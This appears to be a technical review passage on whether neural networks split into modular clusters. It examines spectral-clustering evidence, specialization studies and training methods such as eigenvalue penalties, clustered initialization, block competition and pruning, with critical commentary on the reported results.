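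Hod and colleagues present the method as a way to screen a network for subclusters worth studying more closely. They acknowledge that importance and coherence may be poor guides to whether a person could understand a subcluster. For ordinary networks, the method also does not identify what a subcluster computes or how subclusters work together.

### When separate structure leads to separate function

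The screening would be more useful if structural separation reliably led to specialization. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) tested this in a network whose structure they controlled. The network has two groups of 100 neurons, and every neuron is connected to all the others in its group. Each group receives its own handwritten digit. The network must output one of the digits if both are even or both are odd, and the other digit if one is even and one is odd. Each group could therefore specialize in its own digit and send the other group a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

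The researchers varied the number of connections between the groups from one in each direction to all 10,000. They measured how well each digit could be read from each group through a narrow retrained output, which group contained the weights needed to recognize a digit, and how closely a group's activity followed each digit. On all three measures, separating the groups increased specialization only when the separation was extreme. On the measure based on weights, specialization stayed low until only about 11% of the possible connections between the groups were present. On the other two, it began to rise only below 1%.

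In n-cut terms, these thresholds correspond to about 1% and 10% of a group's connections leaving it, if every connection counts equally. Groups with about 15% leaving could still show little or no specialization. In the trained image classifiers of the previous section, between 34% and 74% of an average cluster's edge weight leaves it. The comparison is loose, because Béna and Goodman counted connections rather than summing weights, and their network had two groups rather than twelve clusters. Still, the image classifiers are so far from the thresholds that their n-cuts alone give little reason to expect specialized clusters.

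Whether groups of neurons specialize depends on more than how separate they are. In the same kind of simple setup, Béna and Goodman found in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025) that specialization emerged only when the features of the environment were meaningfully separable, and more readily when the network's resources were tightly limited. Specialization also changed over time as information flowed between the groups, so a fixed assignment of neurons to jobs may be too simple for networks that process information over many steps.

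A network can also have specialized parts that clustering its neurons does not reveal. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, argue that neurons are only "wires" and that the weights do the computing, so two functions can share neurons while using different weights. They start from a sub-task instead of a cluster. They freeze a trained network and train a mask on the sub-task that keeps or removes each weight, with a penalty for every weight kept. The remaining weights form a subnetwork that can perform the sub-task.

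In one experiment, a network learned to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the result. The masks for the two operations shared many weights near the input and output but fewer in the middle, so the operations were partly separate. When a feedforward network kept only the weights for one operation and its input specified the other, it tended to perform the operation whose weights remained.

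Another network had to perform two separate additions, $a+b$ and $c+d$. It learned addition twice, in mostly separate weights. Removing all the weights needed for the first sum cut a feedforward network's accuracy on that sum from 100% to 20%, while accuracy on the other sum fell only to 94%. This weakens the analogy with software, where a programmer would write one addition routine and call it twice. Researchers who can isolate a network's modules may still have to study the same function several times.

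Csordás and colleagues also found weights specific to single classes in CNNs trained on CIFAR-10. They trained a mask on all classes but one, so that the mask removed the weights that only the missing class needed. Accuracy fell sharply on that class and hardly changed on the others. Without the weights for airplanes, the network tended to label airplanes as birds or ships, which also often appear against a blue background. Hod and colleagues found almost no class specialization in clusters of neurons. The networks differed, but the two results are compatible if class-specific weights are scattered across many neurons, so that clustering neurons would miss them.

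However, training a mask can find subnetworks that perform well even in a network with random weights. Béna and Goodman, who used a similar method, checked that masks worked substantially better on their trained networks than on random ones. A mask can show that a subnetwork is able to do a job without showing that the full network does the job that way.

Whether neurons do "the same job" also depends on how their similarity is measured. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) grouped the neurons in each hidden layer of simple MLPs using several similarity measures. Upstream measures compare how neurons respond to inputs, for example whether their activations vary together. Downstream measures compare how neurons affect the output or the training error. Groupings were usually similar within each family of measures but had little in common between the two families,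 so neurons that respond to the same inputs may not contribute to the same results.

The n-cut treats a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights alike, so its clusters mix upstream and downstream similarity. The visualization score is an upstream measure and the accuracy drop is a downstream one, so a subcluster can do well on one and badly on the other without either measure being wrong. Dropout greatly increased the modularity of Lange and colleagues' networks, as it did in the n-cut results.

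### Whether neurons are the right units

All the clustering so far treats each neuron or channel as a node. Filan doubts that this is the right choice, because a network may represent something useful as a combination of neurons, and that combination would then make a better node. Filan suggests finding such combinations by factorizing the matrix of activations or by training an autoencoder, a second network that describes each activation pattern with a few active features from a large set. Parameter decomposition, a more recent approach, splits a network's weights into components instead of using neurons as units.

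The n-cut results on image classifiers do not apply directly to transformers, the design behind the large language models that interpretability researchers now most want to understand. Transformers process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and their attention layers determine how much information each token receives from the others. That amount depends on the text, so no fixed weight describes the connection between two tokens. Filan writes that there is no obvious way to turn an attention layer into a weighted graph. It is also unclear how to represent a computation over many tokens without copying the same layers once for each token.

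One way to avoid both problems is to look for modules in the activations of a single layer, without building a graph. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, argue that a network can keep two functions separate even when every neuron takes part in both. For example, if one neuron's activation is $a+b$ and another's is $a-b$, each neuron mixes the two quantities, but the sum of the activations depends only on $a$ and the difference only on $b$. Taking the sum and difference amounts to rotating the axes by 45 degrees and rescaling them.

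The researchers look for such separations at three levels. They first try to assign whole neurons to each function, then allow any rotation of the activation space, and finally allow any invertible linear transformation within a limit on how much it distorts the space. At each level, they train the transformation to produce one block of coordinates for each of the two functions and a third block for everything else. The strongest evidence of modularity is a double dissociation, in which erasing either function's block impairs only that function.

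One study looked for double dissociation between two tasks that require different computations, in recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. In networks with the tanh activation function, assigning neurons to tasks by how much their activity varied in each produced no double dissociation, scoring 0.00 on the study's index. A direct search for the best assignment reached only 0.08. Rotation raised the score to 0.37, and a general linear transformation raised it to 0.47. Networks with the softplus activation function scored 0.59 with whole neurons. Whether neurons are good units can therefore depend on the activation function.

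The same approach worked on transformers. In Swin-Base, a vision transformer, the researchers tried to separate an image's content from its artistic style. They used each block to find the images most similar to a given one. When the blocks consisted of whole neurons, the style block was only 1.1 times as likely as the content block to return images in the same style. After rotation the ratio was 7.2, and after a general linear transformation it was 16.1. In language models, sentence structure and meaning also separated much better after a transformation than with whole neurons.

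These results strengthen the case that clustering neurons can miss real modules, but Saha and colleagues answer a different question. They have to choose the two functions in advance and supply examples that vary one while holding the other fixed, whereas spectral clustering can be run without any prior idea of what a network's parts might do. Their evidence is also weaker for the larger models. In the recurrent networks they erased blocks and measured the damage, but in the vision and language models they only compared which images or sentences each block represented similarly. They did not test, for instance, whether erasing the content block would stop a vision model from recognizing objects while leaving its ability to judge texture intact.

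## Training networks to be more modular

After ordinary training, most networks are at most slightly more clusterable than the same networks with their weights shuffled, and their clusters seldom perform functions that a person would recognize. Several groups have therefore tried to make networks modular during training. They have separated the weights in fully connected layers fairly easily, but have had more difficulty getting the separated parts to do distinct work.

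### Penalizing the eigenvalues

The 2021 clusterability paper proposed two methods. One adds a penalty to the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. Filan and colleagues penalize eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian rather than the n-cut. The n-cut is awkward to use as a penalty because it depends on a partition, and a small change in the weights can move neurons abruptly from one cluster to another. By theorems known as the Cheeger inequalities, if the $k$-th smallest eigenvalue is close to zero, the graph splits into $k$ parts with little weight between them.

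To reduce an eigenvalue, the training process needs to know how it responds to each weight. $L_{\text{norm}}$ has the same eigenvalues as the symmetric matrix $L_{\text{sym}}=D^{-1/2}LD^{-1/2}$, and there is a simple formula for symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues are all different. If $u_k$ is the eigenvector of length 1 that belongs to the eigenvalue $\lambda_k$, then for any weight $w$

$$\frac{\partial\lambda_k}{\partial w}=\sum_{i,j}(u_k)_i\,(u_k)_j\,\frac{\partial (L_{\text{sym}})_{ij}}{\partial w}.$$

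In the toy network with two parallel paths, the second eigenvalue is 0.2, twice the share of a neuron's edge weight that crosses to the other path. Halving the cross weights from 0.1 to 0.05 lowers the eigenvalue to about 0.105, so the penalty pushes those weights toward zero.

Computing eigenvalues was slow, so the researchers tested the method on small MLPs with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, trained on MNIST digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels. The slowness was largely due to a coding problem that they noticed only when the paper was ready to publish. They penalized the second, third and fourth eigenvalues and trained ten networks in each condition.

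| Eigenvalue penalty | Pruning | N-cut | N-cut of shuffles | Networks that beat all 50 shuffles | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| yes | no | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| no | yes | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| yes | yes | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

Filan and colleagues draw two conclusions that hold only in some conditions: that "little accuracy is lost", and that the penalty makes networks more clusterable in both absolute and relative terms. Without pruning, accuracy did not suffer, but the penalized networks were on average less clusterable than their own shuffles. With pruning, they were more clusterable than their shuffles, but the error rate rose from 6.6% to 10.4%.

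In the pruned networks, the penalty lowered the n-cut by 1.60 and the n-cut of the shuffles by 1.12. About 70% of the improvement therefore came from changing the mix of large and small weights, and the rest from arranging them better.

### Starting with clusters

The other 2021 method changes only the initial weights. After the usual random initialization, the researchers randomly give each hidden neuron one of $c$ tags. They multiply the weights between neurons with different tags by a number $\beta$ below 1, and the weights between neurons with the same tag by $1+(1-\beta)(c-1)$.

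The MLPs used 10 tags and $\beta=0.6$, which multiplies the weights between same-tag neurons by 4.6 and the other weights by 0.6. About one pair of neurons in ten shares a tag, so the average size of the weights stays the same (0.1 × 4.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1). But the share of the weight between hidden layers that lies within the tagged groups rises from 10% to 46%.

This worked well in MLPs. Pruned MNIST networks had an average n-cut of 5.75, against 9.20 for their shuffles and 8.88 for pruned networks with ordinary initialization. On average, 48% of a cluster's edge weight went to other clusters, compared with 74% under ordinary initialization. Test accuracy was almost unchanged at 98.3%. On Fashion-MNIST, the n-cut was 6.27, against 9.07 for the shuffles.

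Training probably preserved this structure more than it created it. The paper gives no n-cut for the tagged networks before training, but ordinary training without pruning lowers an MLP's n-cut only from about 10.3 to 10.0. The tagged networks scored 8.72 after training but before pruning, so most of the difference must come from their starting weights. Pruning then sharpened the division. Same-tag weights start almost eight times as large as the others and make up about a tenth of the weights between hidden layers, the same share that pruning keeps.

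The tags are random, so the groups have no connection to the task at the start. Training could still give each group its own function, but Filan and colleagues did not test whether it did.

The method had little effect on CNNs. Small CNNs trained on MNIST scored 10.53 without pruning, compared with 10.69 after ordinary initialization. With pruning they scored 10.15 and were less clusterable than their shuffles, as were the VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10. The comparison with MLPs is not quite fair, because the researchers set $\beta$ to 0.8 for CNNs, which puts only 28% of the weight within the tagged groups. A stronger bias toward those groups might have worked better, though it might also have reduced accuracy.

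### Rewarding weights inside fixed clusters

A simpler penalty avoids both eigenvalues and clustering algorithms. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, divide the neurons on each side of a weight matrix into equal blocks before training and pair the blocks up. They then measure the share of the squared weights that lies within the pairs:

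$$C=\frac{\sum_{i,j\text{ in the same cluster}}W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2}.$$

The loss is the usual error minus $\lambda C$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the reward. The blocks can be arbitrary because training can move computations between neurons to increase $C$. The researchers also tried choosing the clusters with a version of spectral clustering, but its small initial advantage disappeared during training.

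The reward separates weights effectively. In Pythia-70m, a small language model, two epochs of further training with the reward raised $C$ with four clusters from 0.24, about the 0.25 expected by chance, to 0.97. A one-layer transformer learned modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division) perfectly, with every component completely split into clusters. Its internal representation of the numbers closely resembled an ordinary network's, which suggests that it used the same algorithm.

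Squaring the weights makes the clusters look more separate than they would in n-cut terms. For example, if a network had four clusters, with all weights inside clusters one size and all weights between clusters another, a $C$ of 0.97 would still leave about a quarter of the absolute weight between clusters.

Golechha and colleagues report no loss of overall performance on the models and tasks they tested. Their clustered CNN scored above 95% on every CIFAR-10 class. That figure probably refers to training images, because the CNN has a single convolutional layer and the much deeper VGG networks of the 2021 paper reached only 86 to 91% on new images.

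To see what the clusters did, the researchers ran the CNN with only one cluster active, and then with only that cluster disabled. One cluster was sufficient and necessary for recognizing deer, and another for trucks. The paper's original abstract accordingly describes "different, disjoint, and smaller circuits", where a circuit is the part of a network that carries out a given task. The abstract of a later version, retitled *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, reports that clustered models form smaller circuits but do not show more task specialization.

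The language model results also point to overlap more than specialization. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 small on Wikipedia text, then tested it with only one of four clusters active at a time. In the model trained without the reward, all four clusters failed individually on about 30% of the samples that the full model had predicted correctly. With the reward, this share fell to about 1%. But for many samples, three of the four clusters each predicted correctly on their own, so the clusters can work independently without having distinct jobs.

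The evidence for smaller circuits comes from removing connections that don't contribute to recognizing a given class. On CIFAR-10, the circuits that remained in the ordinary network had on average 61% more parameters than those in the clustered one, so a person would have less to examine in the clustered network. Part of this difference may come from the reward itself, which pushes weights between clusters toward zero, making them easy to remove. A comparison with an equally sparse network without clusters would show how much the clusters themselves contribute.

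### Making groups of neurons compete

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, argue that modules should come from how a network uses its neurons. They leave the weights unconstrained, divide a layer into blocks, and measure how strongly each block responds to an input. Only the block with the strongest response stays active. The rest output zero, so the training error adjusts only the active block.

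Two further terms in the loss affect how the blocks compete. The first rewards a clear winner for each input. Alone, it could let a single block win every time, since a block that wins more often also receives more training. The second term therefore rewards using all the blocks about equally over a batch of images. Neither term uses the class labels. Blocks also compete for neurons, so one block can grow at the expense of others.

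They measured specialization by the mutual information between an image's class and the block that responds most strongly. This is 0 if the two are independent. With four equally used blocks, it reaches its maximum of about 1.39 if images of the same class always produce the strongest response in the same block. The table shows results for the second fully connected layer of a small CNN. "Clustered" networks were trained with the reward of Golechha and colleagues.

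| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | ordinary | 58.8% | 0.04 |
| ImageNet-100 | clustered | 57.7% | 0.05 |
| ImageNet-100 | competition | 57.8% | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-100 | ordinary | 47.8% | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | clustered | 49.0% | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-100 | competition | 48.9% | 0.49 |

Rossigneux and Haroun's results hardly support their claim that enforcing clusterability damages accuracy. The clustered networks lost about one point on ImageNet-100, as did the competing networks, and lost nothing on CIFAR-100 or on two random selections of ImageNet classes. There is stronger evidence that clustering the weights does not give the clusters meaningful roles. In the competing networks, by contrast, classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a block about three times as often as expected by chance.

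Mutual information favors the competing networks, though, because their training rewards them for having one block that clearly responds most strongly. Disabling blocks is a fairer test. Rossigneux and Haroun disabled each block and compared the accuracy lost on the classes that mostly use it with the accuracy lost on all other classes. In the third fully connected layer, the difference was 18 percentage points for competing networks, 14 for clustered ones and 7 for ordinary ones. In the second layer, it was 11 points for competing networks, 22 for clustered ones and 11 for ordinary ones.

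By this measure, competition produced no more specialization than ordinary training in the second layer. The clustered networks scored surprisingly well, but they divided the classes very unevenly among their blocks. One block was the main one for 69 of the 100 classes in the second layer and for 86 in the third, whereas each competing block was the main one for between 23 and 28. The ordinary networks also help to explain why the findings of Golechha and colleagues changed between versions. Even arbitrary blocks of an ordinary network matter more for some classes than for others, so finding a cluster that is essential for deer does not prove that clustering created a specialist.

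Competition produces blocks that can work alone. When the researchers kept all blocks active during training, each class still came to depend more on some blocks than others. But accuracy fell when they then left only one block active, because the blocks had learned to rely on each other. An n-cut of the weight graph would miss the independence that competition produces, because any block may have strong connections to the next layer.

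### Tasks with known modules

Nobody knows which modules a network trained on an ordinary image dataset should have. Researchers can avoid this problem by building tasks from independent parts and checking whether the network's structure matches those parts.

*Neural Sculpting* (Patil, Michael and Dovrolis, 2023) began with logical functions of a few bits. In one function, two outputs depend only on the first two inputs, and two other outputs depend only on the remaining inputs. Ordinary networks with two or three hidden layers learned this function perfectly, but their connections between unrelated inputs and outputs were not detectably weaker than those between related ones.

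One method prunes the network without rewarding clusters. It first removes the least useful hidden neurons, retrains, and repeats for as long as the network keeps its original accuracy. It then does the same with individual connections. The order matters when several outputs reuse the same intermediate result, because removing only connections often left that result spread over too many neurons, while removing neurons first forced the network to compute it in a few. Finally, an algorithm groups neurons that lead to the same later neurons and merges strongly connected groups across layers.

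The method also worked on images. Networks received two handwritten digits and had to name both, and in 33 of 36 trials pruning produced two completely separate modules. Sparsity alone can therefore reveal modules when the task consists of independent parts. On a harder task, which computed three logical functions from two digits, the researchers recovered the three output modules in most trials but the two digit modules only in deeper networks, and they often could not divide the middle layers. The structure they found in logical functions also depended on the network's depth, not only on the task. They used different thresholds to detect modules in the logical and image tasks, and suitable thresholds would be hard to choose for a task with unknown parts.

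Noise can have a similar effect without removing any connections. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, the researchers worked out why noise that grows with a neuron's activation separates pathways. If the noise is proportional to the activation $h_j$, neuron $j$ passes on to neuron $i$ an expected squared error proportional to $W_{ij}^2h_j^2$. A neuron that responds to irrelevant inputs therefore adds error that the output could have avoided. They turned this into a penalty that needs no noise:

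$$L_{\text{WA}}=\sum_{\text{layers}}\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2\,h_j^2.$$

Networks trained with this penalty on four independent functions developed four separate pathways. If the noise has the same size for every neuron, the penalty no longer depends on the activations and becomes ordinary L2 regularization, which produced no modules on this task. Dropout produced modular connections, even when it switched off only 5% of neurons at a time.

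The penalty also worked when the task required some mixing, and the networks mixed signals only where the task required it. When two inputs had to be combined before the network applied the four functions, the first layer formed three groups and the later layers formed four. When the task combined two of the functions' results instead, the pathways stayed separate until the last layer.

The number of training examples needed to find modules this way grew exponentially with the number of independent inputs. A network can learn that an output doesn't depend on an input only from comparisons between examples that are close together, and such examples become rare as inputs are added. Building in the separation from the start can make learning easier. A network with separate blocks for two inputs learned a bell-shaped function from half its domain and usually predicted the other half correctly,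 while a fully connected network of the same size did not. But the designer must first work out which inputs are separate in the task.
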